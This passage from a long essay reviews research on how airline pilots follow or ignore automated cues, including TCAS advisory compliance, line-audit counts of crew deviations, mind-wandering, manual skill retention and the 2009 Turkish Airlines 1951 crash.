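| Boston, climb RAs | Responding within 5 seconds and reaching 1,500 feet a minute | 13% | 63% | not separate | 24% |
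| US, climb and descend RAs | At least 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% | not separate | not separate | not separate |
| Europe, Method A | Required vertical speed reached after 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | not separate | 34% |
| Europe, Method B | As much change after 8 seconds as a standard response allows | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

In the remaining European cases, about one in twenty, the pilots responded too strongly.

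The two European rows describe largely the same flights, but the share of RAs flown in the opposite direction is 34% under Method A and 1% under Method B. Method A follows guidance that EUROCONTROL wrote with IATA, and uses only the vertical speed after eight seconds. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS instructs the crew to level off. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at a quarter of *g* will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute at the eight-second mark. Under Method B, this pilot is counted as following the RA. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A overcounts opposite responses, and their figures for level-off instructions to climbing aircraft support this. Among RAs that lasted long enough to measure, the opposite share fell from 42% after eight seconds to 22% after twelve and 14% after sixteen.

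Method B's figure of 1% is therefore closer to the share of pilots who deliberately or mistakenly manoeuvred the wrong way. The other 99% were not necessarily safe, because Method B counts an aircraft that was already descending and keeps descending after a climb RA as "no response".

Compliance with climb and descend RAs was poor by either method. Even by Method B, pilots fully followed only 29% of climb RAs and 34% of descend RAs, and in most other cases they responded too weakly or not at all. In the few encounters where the aircraft came very close, aircraft whose pilots followed a descend RA passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet when pilots did not respond. Those averages come from five and nine encounters, so they indicate the direction of the effect but are not a reliable measure of its size.

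### Why pilots respond weakly

One common explanation is that pilots see the other aircraft and judge that they don't need to manoeuvre. The evidence for this is good in the United States, where controllers often let pilots keep their own distance by eye. Londner and Moss found that only 29% of crews complied when an RA told them to reverse a climb or descent, and only 7% did so on parallel approaches. Obeying a climb RA on a parallel approach means abandoning the landing because of an aircraft the crew may have been watching all along. Half of all US RAs occur when the aircraft are safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, so ignoring one often does no harm.

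However, what pilots see can mislead them. SUST, the Swiss accident investigation body, described a Lufthansa crew who ignored a climb RA because climbing would have hidden an Air France aircraft from view. The crew expected it to pass behind them and may have judged its path correctly, but they could not know whether the Air France crew was about to change that path in response to another instruction.

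The European results fit this explanation less well. If pilots ignored RAs mainly because they could see the traffic, they should comply more often at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot. Yet by Method A, pilots above 29,000 feet followed only 14% of climb RAs and 17% of descend RAs. The results from Method B, which separates weak responses from none, also count against the explanation, because a pilot who had decided to ignore an RA would have no reason to follow it partway. Across all altitudes, pilots responded in the right direction but too weakly to 39% of climb and descend RAs, and did not respond at all to 23%.

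Lack of practice may be a better explanation. The European data contain 1,256 initial RAs in about nine million flight hours, or roughly one every 7,000 hours, so a pilot would get two or three in an 18,000-hour career. Airline pilots also train to fly smoothly, and a quarter of *g* feels abrupt in a cabin full of passengers. If so, many pilots mean to obey but respond too gently. The radar data cannot confirm this because they don't record pilots' intentions.

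Some errors came from the wording of the commands. Older versions of TCAS said "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and OPSGROUP reports that crews often increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off".

Airline crews fully followed 59% of RAs by Method B, compared with 40% for business-jet crews. When Londner and Moss applied their compliance rates to simulated encounters, pilots tended to be least likely to respond where the risk of collision was highest. A safety study that applied one average rate to every encounter would therefore overestimate the protection TCAS provides.

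Michalski and Drozdowski also found that, over 14 days, 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only, so their crews could not have received an RA during that time. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected the wrong setting. Other aircraft still appear on the display in that setting, so a pilot may take the absence of an RA as reassurance. This would be a true omission error involving the same system whose commands pilots often fail to follow.

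### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

One remedy for pilots who respond too gently is to let the autopilot carry out the RA, an option Airbus offers on some of its aircraft. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, tested this in a simulator, along with a training programme and changes to the traffic display. Overall, pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, and on average their aircraft did what the RA required for 96.6% of the RA's duration.

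Training improved compliance, and the new display made no significant difference. Automatic execution increased the share of runs with full compliance but did much worse on one kind of RA, the crossing climb, which takes the aircraft up through the other's altitude. The published summary gives no reason, but pilots may have taken over from the autopilot because they distrusted a manoeuvre that first brought them closer to the threat. If so, pilots still decide whether to obey an RA under automatic execution, because they can interrupt it.

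IATA planned to add Method B in 2025 to the data service that airlines use to compare their performance. This would allow measurements from the aircraft's own recorders, which are more precise than radar. No compliance rates appear to be public from Method B or for ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems whose designers use a probabilistic model to choose the best advisory in each situation. Londner and Moss's results suggest that such a model should include how likely pilots are to obey, because a climb that most crews would fly could be safer than a theoretically better descent that they would ignore.

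### Would obeying a wrong advisory be automation bias?

The rules require pilots to obey a resolution advisory at once, which means relying on an automated cue in place of other information, so one could argue that regulators require automation bias.

That description leaves out why the rule exists. A crew that waits five more seconds to check loses about 125 feet of separation, and most of what it could check would not reveal what the other crew was about to do. Engineers and regulators weighed the risks in advance by simulating millions of encounters. A crew that obeys the command relies on that work as well as on the alert.

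The 757 crew at Überlingen is the hardest case for this argument, because they followed the command to descend and died in the collision. According to FlightGlobal, they were the only party the German investigators did not criticise. Their descent was harmful only because the Tu-154 was also descending, and a bad outcome alone does not make following the command a commission error.

Obeying an RA could still be automation bias where the rules leave the decision to the crew. EUROCONTROL gives RAs priority over everything except basic dangers such as hitting the ground. A crew that followed a descend RA during a pull-up warning from the terrain system would be making a commission error in the ordinary sense. None of the studies above tested such a case, so they do not show how prone pilots are to automation bias with TCAS.

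These findings show that pilots don't obey every urgent message from a computer. All the pilots in the 1998 Ames experiment shut down an engine after a false fire message, while the airline pilots at MIT did not fully follow the commanded manoeuvre in two cases out of five. The MIT pilots could watch the intruder on a display, and turning away was an obvious alternative. The Ames pilots also had evidence against the message, but pilots practise only one response to a fire message. Whether pilots defer to an alert may depend less on how much they trust automation than on whether they already have another plan.

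## What crews do on ordinary flights, 1994 to 2026

Most flights involve neither a resolution advisory nor a fire message, and crews rely on routine defences: checklists, callouts, and monitoring each other. These defences usually leave no record when they work, so the first large count of their failures came from accidents.

### Errors that nobody challenged

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covered 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the board had carried out a major investigation and cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The NTSB identified 302 errors from the files. Seventy were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's error, and these occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70 failures, the board had named the unchallenged error as a cause.

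First officers made 54 of the 70 failures, largely because the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents. Crews left 11 of 73 procedural errors unchallenged, but 28 of 51 errors in tactical decisions, such as continuing an approach that the captain should have abandoned. Most of those 28 were failures to act. The NTSB suggested that when a captain fails to act, a first officer has no clear moment to object and may wait, hoping the captain will correct the error. Crews face a similar difficulty when an automated system fails to turn the aircraft and gives no alert.

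The figure of 31 accidents out of 37 does not show how often pilots miss each other's errors, because accident files would consist mostly of missed errors even if pilots caught 99 of every 100 dangerous ones. The NTSB also could not tell whether the silent pilot had missed the error or had noticed it and said nothing. None of the aircraft had the latest glass cockpits of the time, so the study is more about how pilots monitor each other than how they monitor automation. The NTSB thought the newer cockpits could improve monitoring, by giving the pilot flying more time for it, or worsen it, because one pilot cannot easily see what the other is typing.

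### How an audit works

Finding out how often crews make and catch errors requires watching flights that end normally. In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), observers, often from the airline itself, write an account of each phase of the flight and code what happened under several headings. They record threats, which are difficulties the crew did not create, such as bad weather or a late change of runway. They also record errors, how the crew dealt with them, and any "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong speed or a system left in the wrong setting. Finally, they rate the crew's performance, including its management of the automation.

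*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) cites early audits of 314 flights at three airlines. Observers recorded an average of 1.84 errors per flight, and crews caught 36% of them.

Being watched may change what crews do. On the 60 flights that Dismukes and Berman studied, the captain flew 37 times and the first officer 23, although pilots commonly take turns. Some captains may have chosen to fly because an observer was there, though chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about 7% of the time. If crews were more careful than usual, the audits undercount errors. Observers can also affect the flight directly, because anyone in the observer's seat has to speak up about a serious safety problem.

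### Fifteen deviations per flight

Ben Berman, an airline pilot with long experience of these audits, observed all 60 flights, 39 of them as part of a LOSA. He tried to record every time a crew deviated from the airline's written procedures, however slightly. He and Key Dismukes of NASA Ames called these "deviations" rather than "errors" because some were sensible responses to circumstances. He recorded 899 deviations, an average of about 15 per flight, with a range from 1 to 38.

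| Kind of deviation | Number | Per flight | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Callouts late or omitted | 211 | 3.5 | 6% |
| Required verifications omitted | 113 | 1.9 | 1% |
| Aircraft's state or position not monitored | 67 | 1.1 | 13% |
| Flying, navigating, communicating and planning | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

The two pilots corrected 129 deviations, about 14% of the total. Air traffic controllers corrected another 17, Berman himself 11, flight attendants two and aircraft systems two.

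The 18% figure, which Dismukes and Berman found disquieting, is a poor measure of how well crews catch dangerous errors. Some deviations, such as a late callout, are over before anyone can correct them. Excluding the three monitoring categories raises the share corrected to 27%. In a closer analysis of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no discernible consequence beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 deviations put the aircraft into an undesired state, an average of more than one per flight.

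The most common single deviation, seen in 137 cases, was omitting the "1,000 feet to go" call or making it only after the automated altitude alerter chimed. A pilot should make this call as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, at about the same moment the chime sounds. Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews missed it about a third of the time. A call prompted by the chime is no longer an independent check. If the crew has set the automation incorrectly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who is waiting for it may not check the altitude at all. In 1991, Billings had described pilots coming to depend on altitude alerters in this way. But reliance on the chime isn't the only explanation, because the call is due within a few seconds, and a pilot who is listening to a controller at that moment may be right to delay it.

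Other deviations involved the automation directly. While one flight was climbing through 9,000 feet, a controller asked for 270 knots above 10,000 feet. The captain programmed 270 knots, and the aircraft accelerated at once, breaking the 250-knot limit that applies below 10,000. Berman recorded 40 deviations in using the FMS and 18 in using the autopilot's control panel. Someone corrected 14 of the 18 panel deviations but only 16 of the 40 FMS deviations. Dismukes and Berman thought crews corrected deviations more often when the consequences were easy to notice. That could explain the difference, since a wrong panel setting often affects the aircraft immediately, while a wrong route entry may have no effect until much later.

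Berman also saw the kind of failure to act that the NTSB had found in its accident files. Eleven approaches were unstable at some point, for example because the aircraft was too fast. Eight crews continued past the height at which their airline required them to go around. All eight approaches became stable before landing, but the one that stabilized lowest, at 200 feet, ended in a long landing. A crew that has done this several times without trouble on long runways may underestimate the risk on a short one.

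Captains who were monitoring caught 28% of the deviations made by the first officer flying, while first officers caught 12% of those made by captains. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or spoke up less. In earlier simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, the most common reason pilots of both ranks gave for staying silent was that they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention. The second most common was that they had not noticed it. Monitoring pilots therefore probably noticed some of the deviations that went uncorrected.

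Pilots who had not flown together before also did worse. Eight such crews averaged 22.4 deviations, against 14.2 for the others, but the difference was only marginally significant because there were so few crews. In the accidents the NTSB reviewed, 11 of the 15 crews with available information were on their first day together. In Berman's sample, the figure was 18 of 56.

All these counts depend on one observer, Berman, who judged whether pilots had looked at something by which way their heads were turned, and who recorded more checklist and flying deviations on the aircraft he knew best. Crews also had many opportunities to deviate. One airline's checklists had 197 items, and Dismukes and Berman put the overall rate of deviation at probably well under 1% of opportunities. But the rate varied widely, and crews missed one type of call a third of the time.

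### How audits rate the use of automation

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group analysed audit records from more than 2,200 flights for its 2013 report. Observers had rated the crew's management of automation as poor or marginal in 3% of cases before take-off, 10% during take-off and climb, and 12% during descent, approach and landing. They rated it outstanding in 2%, 5% and 8% of cases in the same three phases.

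Crews' use of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor and marginal ratings after take-off. During descent and approach, that works out at about one flight in twenty. Some crews called out the modes correctly and cross-checked them, as procedures required, but still became confused about what the aircraft would do. Crews who avoided confusion did so by working out beforehand what a mode would do and discussing it in more detail than the procedures required. Several airlines told the group that they had emphasised mode callouts too much, at the expense of watching where the aircraft was going.

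The records also showed crews regularly switching to simpler modes, such as vertical speed, because the FMS could not easily handle a controller's instruction. One airline described a descent restriction that pilots could type into a particular FMS in the usual way. The entry looked right at a glance but produced wrong guidance. A crew that followed this guidance without checking it against the clearance would make a commission error.

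Observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20% of flights. Most were presumably minor, but airline crews deal with faults much more often than one might guess from how rarely accidents happen.

The ratings are less precise than the percentages make them look, because observers at different airlines may have judged "poor" by different standards. The flights took place before September 2013, so the results cannot show whether crews manage automation better in 2026.

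### What pilots think about when all is well

An observer cannot see whether a pilot facing the instruments is thinking about them, so for *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked pilots directly. Nine captains and nine first officers, all active on the Boeing 747-400, each flew a routine arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a NASA Ames simulator, with a member of the research team in the other seat. They had to cross one waypoint at 16,000 feet and the next at 6,000 feet and 250 knots.

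Every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. The pilot answered "1" for the task at hand, "2" for something else about the flight, such as planning ahead, or "3" for something unrelated, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times, for a total of 144 answers.

The pilots chose how much automation to use. They could let the vertical navigation function (VNAV) manage the descent, or plan it themselves and set each altitude and speed on the control panel.

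| Situation when asked | Answers | Task at hand | Planning and other flight matters | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an altitude or speed target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the targets | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off those controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

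Pilots using more automation thought less about the task at hand and more about the rest of the flight, as advocates of automation had hoped. Their minds did not wander more than those of pilots using less automation. Pilots' minds wandered more when the flight was going well, regardless of the level of automation.

The comparison between levels of automation is weak because the pilots chose the level themselves. A pilot who expects a controller to change the clearance may avoid VNAV and also concentrate on the immediate task, so the expected change could explain both. The comparison also includes only 24 answers from pilots using less automation.

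Casner and Schooler noted that people spend about 30% of their waking lives thinking about something other than what they are doing, and said they saw roughly the same proportion in pilots. Their own counts put the figure for pilots at 18% (26 of 144 answers). They expected more mind wandering on long flights, because the arrival they studied was short and demanding and the pilots knew researchers were evaluating them.

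Mind wandering is not always harmful, and short mental breaks can help people stay alert. Casner and Schooler thought their pilots were disciplined about when they let their minds wander. But pilots can judge whether a moment is safe only from what they see and hear. If the automation fails to load a new altitude and no alert sounds, the flight may seem to be going well, and the pilots' attention may drift just when they need to check. The experiment did not test this, because it did not measure whether pilots whose minds had wandered missed anything.

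### When to look and what to ask

One response to these findings was to tell pilots when monitoring matters most. Dismukes and Berman credit Robert Sumwalt and colleagues with drawing the industry's attention to monitoring from 1999 onwards. Much of the resulting advice is to postpone non-urgent tasks until a less vulnerable part of the flight. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute takes 30 seconds to climb the last 1,000 feet before levelling off, so a pilot who leaves the paperwork until afterwards loses little time.

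A first officer who puts off entering take-off data to watch a complicated taxi route may hold up the departure, and a captain who notices only the delay will discourage the habit. Airlines therefore need to persuade captains of the benefit, as well as the pilots who are monitoring. Pilots who monitor at the right time also need to know what to look for. In the eye-tracking studies, some pilots looked at a mode that would keep the aircraft level but did nothing.

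Researchers at NASA Ames developed training that treats monitoring as a cycle of asking and answering questions about the aircraft. A pilot might ask whether the aircraft will be low enough at the next waypoint, check the relevant displays, and update their understanding of the situation. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues describe a trial with 19 first officers who had joined a US airline within the previous five years. Each flew two descents and approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator, received an hour of training, and then flew two more.

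The first officers were always the pilot monitoring. The captain was working with the researchers and made scripted errors, a method the NTSB had proposed in 1994 for training, so that every monitoring pilot would have an error to catch. On one approach, he asked for a flap setting at about 190 knots when the limit for that setting was 170. On another, a controller assigned a lower speed at the start of the descent, which made it nearly impossible to be low enough at the next waypoint. The four flights contained 15 such challenges, and first officers succeeded if they noticed the problem and said so.

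Zaal and colleagues analysed eye movements during four of them. Successful first officers appeared to look more at the displays most relevant to the problem and to shift their focus more as the problem changed. This suggests that teaching a fixed order for scanning the instruments may not be best, which fits the idea behind the training. But comparing successful with unsuccessful pilots does not show whether the training worked.

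The design would also make an improvement hard to interpret. All 19 first officers received the training after spending an hour beside a captain who kept making mistakes, and that experience alone could have made them more watchful on the last two flights. To separate the effect of the training from that of practice, researchers would need a comparison group that spent the training time on an unrelated subject.

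## Whether experience protects pilots, 1993 to 2026

The first officers in the NASA training trial had all joined their airline within the previous five years. In the 1998 Ames experiment, more experienced pilots tended more strongly towards automation bias, which suggests that veterans may need such training too. The effect of experience is hard to judge partly because "experience" can mean total flying hours, hours on one automated aircraft, or having seen that aircraft's automation fail.

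### What each kind of experience could do

Pilots learn what a normal flight looks like as they build up hours. After thousands of descents, a pilot may feel that a speed or fuel figure is wrong before working out why. But the automation worked correctly through nearly all of those hours, which gives the pilot good reason to check it less.

Pilots learn how an automated aircraft's modes behave as they log hours on it. In Sarter and Woods's survey, the few pilots who had flown a glass cockpit before were much less likely to say there were features they did not understand. With familiarity, pilots also develop routines, such as calling out a mode before looking at it.

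A pilot who has seen the automation fail knows that it can and what that failure looks like, but may be prepared only for that failure. A captain whose autothrottle once let the speed drop may watch the speed closely for years and still miss a wrong altitude.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of how much one failure should change a pilot's mind, if the pilot knows nothing about a function except how often it has worked. After *n* uses without a failure, the chance of failure next time is 1/(*n* + 2). If the next use fails, the estimate becomes 2/(*n* + 3). A pilot who has used the function 20 times would go from 4.5% to 8.7%, and one who has used it 2,000 times from 0.05% to 0.10%. Both should roughly double their estimate, but the more experienced pilot should still expect the function to work 999 times in 1,000. By the formula for the best interval between looks, doubling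 the failure rate shortens the interval by only about 29%.

### Failures in the laboratory and on the line

The usual baseline for complacency comes from people who were not pilots. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 participants steer and manage fuel by hand in a desktop flight simulation while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The routine's reliability was constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the malfunctions the routine missed, detecting about 33% of them. When monitoring was their only task, participants did it very well regardless of the routine's reliability.

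Some people in the constant-reliability group had a routine that always performed poorly, so frequent failures were not enough to keep them watchful. The changes in reliability seem to have helped the other group.

Galster and Parasuraman (2001) tested general aviation pilots, who fly privately or for business rather than for an airline. All had instrument ratings, which qualify a pilot to fly in cloud. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than when they monitored the engines themselves. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Experience therefore does not protect pilots completely, but a study of pilots alone cannot show whether they are less complacent than other people.

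De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, asked 200 Dutch airline pilots, with a median of 7,500 flying hours, about the last time the automation had surprised them. Such surprises happened about three times a year per pilot, or roughly once every 110 flights for a pilot who flew the median number. Of the 180 pilots who described one, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% rated their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale.

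De Boer and Dekker took this as evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which even one failure may considerably reduce trust. They preferred a model in which pilots fit what they see into their current understanding until it no longer fits. The Laplace calculation suggests a simpler explanation, that one more surprise should hardly change a pilot's trust after thousands of uneventful flights. Some surprises also were not automation failures. Pilots could name several causes, and they often named a wrong manual input or not knowing enough about the aircraft's systems.

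Two other results from the survey offer only weak reassurance. Pilots said they had discovered 89% of the surprises themselves, and only 38 of the 180, about 21%, blamed excessive trust or complacency. The questionnaire asked about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it could not capture errors that nobody noticed, and complacency is hard to recognize in oneself.

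### How long an error goes unnoticed

Most experiments record whether a pilot caught an error, so the result depends on how long the researchers wait. De Boer and colleagues (2014) measured how long automation bias lasted. They had 35 licensed pilots fly an Airbus A320 simulator in which the autothrottle malfunctioned, and described the times with a single-peaked curve. Less experienced pilots were on average less prone to the bias, but they varied more.

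An airline might care more about the variation than the average. Suppose the share of pilots still unaware after *t* seconds is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*m*)^*k*)

where *m* is the time by which half have noticed, and *k* is larger when the pilots are more alike. Take invented values of *m* = 60 and *k* = 6 for experienced pilots, and *m* = 45 and *k* = 3 for the others. The less experienced pilots then need 54 seconds on average and the experienced ones 63. After two minutes, however, 5% of the less experienced pilots are still unaware, against 1.5% of the experienced. If the error becomes dangerous after 40 seconds, the less experienced group is safer, and if it takes two minutes, the experienced group is.

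The experiment included only 35 pilots, too few to reveal much about the few slowest ones, who matter most for safety. The simulator was also fixed to the floor, so pilots could not feel changes in thrust, and veterans may have lost a cue they use in a real aircraft. Still, the average result is consistent with the 1998 result, and neither experiment supports the idea that flight hours alone make a pilot quicker to doubt the automation.

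### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Experience could also protect pilots by preserving the skills they need when the automation is wrong. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew in a simulator at NASA Ames, mostly to an airport they did not know. A working 747 pilot sat in the other seat and carried out tasks on request but, unlike a colleague on a real flight, did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

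The pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact. During the arrival, with neither autopilot nor flight director, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed somewhat more speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot. The go-around was harder, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions their speed strayed by more than ten knots on 12 of 32 assignments. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying with neither system.

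Then the researchers took away the flight management system and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned and reached the beacon without trouble. They struggled later, when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots missed descents they had read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three went below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no navigational error.

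The researchers also disabled the alerts for instrument failures and introduced three faults:

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Seen checking other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

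Nearly every 747 pilot noticed each fault, whereas the pilots in the 1998 Ames experiment missed over half of the silent failures. The 747 pilots were looking at the instruments that failed, and they had just answered a questionnaire about puzzling instrument indications. They did badly after noticing a fault. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters left their altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who checked.

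The altimeter fault also led to the reverse of automation bias, with twelve pilots disregarding the flight director and following the faulty instrument. Distrusting the automation does not protect a pilot who then relies on another single source.

Pilots had the most trouble when they lost reliable airspeed readings, the failure that began the Air France 447 accident. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust, and half the pilots had four or more warnings before they resolved the problem. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling indications in training did no better on any of the three faults.

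Casner and colleagues think pilots lose these skills when they stop following what the automation does. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared hand-eye skills to riding a bike and said cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. The researchers also sampled the pilots' thoughts, as in Casner's earlier study. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 20% of answers with the autopilot on, 12% when pilots flew by hand with the flight director, and 7% when they flew without either. This is better evidence on automation and mind wandering than the earlier study's, because the researchers, not the pilots, chose the level of automation.

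Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigational errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Because only 16 pilots took part, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It is also unclear which caused the other. The experiment shows which skills were weak, but it can't show that automation had weakened them, because nobody had tested these pilots years earlier or compared them with pilots of less automated aircraft.

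Casner, Geven and Williams had reported a related result in 2013. They gave airline pilots emergencies that airlines rehearse, such as a stall or an engine failure on take-off. The pilots handled these emergencies well when they were presented as in training, but much worse when they came unannounced. A pilot may therefore have handled twenty engine failures in a simulator and still have little practice in recognising one. The false fire message at Ames may have caused the opposite problem, a rehearsed response that came too readily.

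### What experienced pilots say they do

The best case for expertise comes from pilots' own accounts of how they check the automation. In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, 77% of whom had flown their current type for more than two years. Many had developed habits they had not been taught in training. One described treating the automation "like a bad copilot" while it changed modes, and another assumed every altitude capture would fail. Some pointed at each change and said it aloud so that the other pilot would look too. One checked six items at every waypoint and every change of course, speed or altitude, starting with whether the time matched the plan.

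These habits address some of the errors that experiments have found. A pilot who expects the altitude capture to fail has a reason to look at the altimeter just when a silent failure would occur. Some other habits are less obviously safe. Several pilots preferred vertical speed mode to VNAV for descents because it kept them more involved, but on the 737-300 that mode can revert to level change without any action by the crew.

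Bhana did not measure whether these pilots caught more errors than others, and people who volunteer for a survey on automation may be unusually careful. A captain who checked other pilots' flying for the airline wrote that most did not back up the automation with basic instrument readings, which is closer to what Berman saw from the observer's seat. In a companion article, *By the Book*, Bhana argued that good written procedures reduce complacency. But one respondent thought standard procedures did not do enough, and said that some colleagues were very good at cross-checking while others did none.

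The survey shows that some pilots have good checking habits and can describe them. An airline could teach these habits to new pilots and plant errors to test whether they use them. This would take far less time than waiting for each pilot to discover the habits alone.

### Advice to fly by hand

The UK CAA's *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills, and that dependence on automation leads them to accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly. Regulators' best-known remedy is more flying by hand, which addresses the loss of skill more directly than the poor monitoring. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to encourage hand flying in suitable conditions, and EASA issued similar advice. The FAA returned to the subject in its 2022 guidance on flight path management.

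Safety bodies were still giving this advice in 2026, at least to private pilots. In November the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US group of government and industry, warned that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill can contribute to crashes into terrain. According to *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026), the committee noted that an autopilot can hide ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor while it holds heading or altitude. It recommended that pilots fly by hand regularly and know how to disconnect the autopilot quickly. General aviation aircraft have simpler equipment than airliners and often only one pilot, so the warning is weak evidence about airline crews.

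There is good evidence that practice keeps hand-flying skills sharp. In a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total hours or hours on the type. But most hand-flying may not give the right practice. In Bhana's survey, 85% of pilots said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, but most pilots in Casner's study who switched off the autopilot kept the flight director on. Casner and colleagues thought following its commands probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp.

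It is much less certain whether hand-flying makes pilots better at noticing problems. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025) describes a test of 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator that behaved like a Piper Seneca, a light twin-engined aircraft. The researchers introduced subtle control problems, which the pilots did not clearly detect sooner when flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens had found an advantage for manual control, but with a much simpler task. Twenty pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Even a clear benefit would apply to periods of hand-flying, and airline crews spend most of each flight on autopilot.

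Practice at diagnosing faults may be more useful. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots rehearse navigation and fault-finding more often, possibly on desktop simulators. Practice also seems to help more when it is varied and unpredictable. In a Dutch simulator experiment, ten pilots rehearsed control failures this way, while ten others rehearsed the same failures predictably. The first group coped better when a later failure surprised them. Airlines could make practice with automation faults unpredictable too, by having an instructor plant a wrong altitude or a false message without warning in a session that is supposedly about something else.

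## Accidents from 2009 to 2019 and the dispute over automation dependency

Regulators urged pilots to fly more by hand partly because of accidents in which crews of highly automated airliners let the speed fall too low or lost control after the autopilot disconnected. Investigators often called such crews dependent on automation, a broader term than automation bias because it covers both pilots who rely on a system they do not understand and pilots who cannot take over from it.

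| Accident | Deaths | What the automation did | Relation to automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951, 2009 | 9 | Closed the throttles for landing, far too early | Omission error |
| Air France 447, 2009 | 228 | Disconnected when it lost reliable airspeed | Mainly a failure to take over |
| Asiana 214, 2013 | 3 | Stopped controlling speed after a pilot's input | Omission error |
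| Lion Air 610, 2018, and Ethiopian 302, 2019 | 346 | Repeatedly pushed the nose down | Little or none |

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot. The first officer, who was flying, was on his 17th training flight with passengers. The captain was his instructor, and a third pilot sat behind them to point out anything they missed.

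The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing radio signals reflected from the ground. At 2,000 feet the left one read −8 feet but passed this value on as valid, so no fault message appeared. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, and the autothrottle from the left. As the crew began the final descent, the autothrottle entered a mode that closes the throttles for touchdown, normally below 27 feet. The autopilot raised the nose to stay on the glidepath as the speed fell.

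The flight mode annunciator (FMA) showed "RETARD", the same word the 737 displays when the autothrottle reduces thrust for an ordinary descent. The crew had reason to expect idle thrust. A controller had turned them towards the runway at short range without clearing them below 2,000 feet, so they were above the glidepath and had to descend and slow down at the same time.

According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010), the aircraft's speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet. At 126 knots the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash. None of the three pilots reacted until 460 feet, when the control columns shook to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward but was probably interrupted when the captain took control, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back.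 Nine seconds after the warning, someone pushed them fully forward. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

The Board concluded that the crew had failed to monitor speed and pitch and had carried out the stall recovery incorrectly. Under the airline's rules they should also have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because they had not finished the landing checklist. But the Board accepted that they could not have known what the altimeter fault would do to the autothrottle, because neither their manuals nor their training explained the connection.

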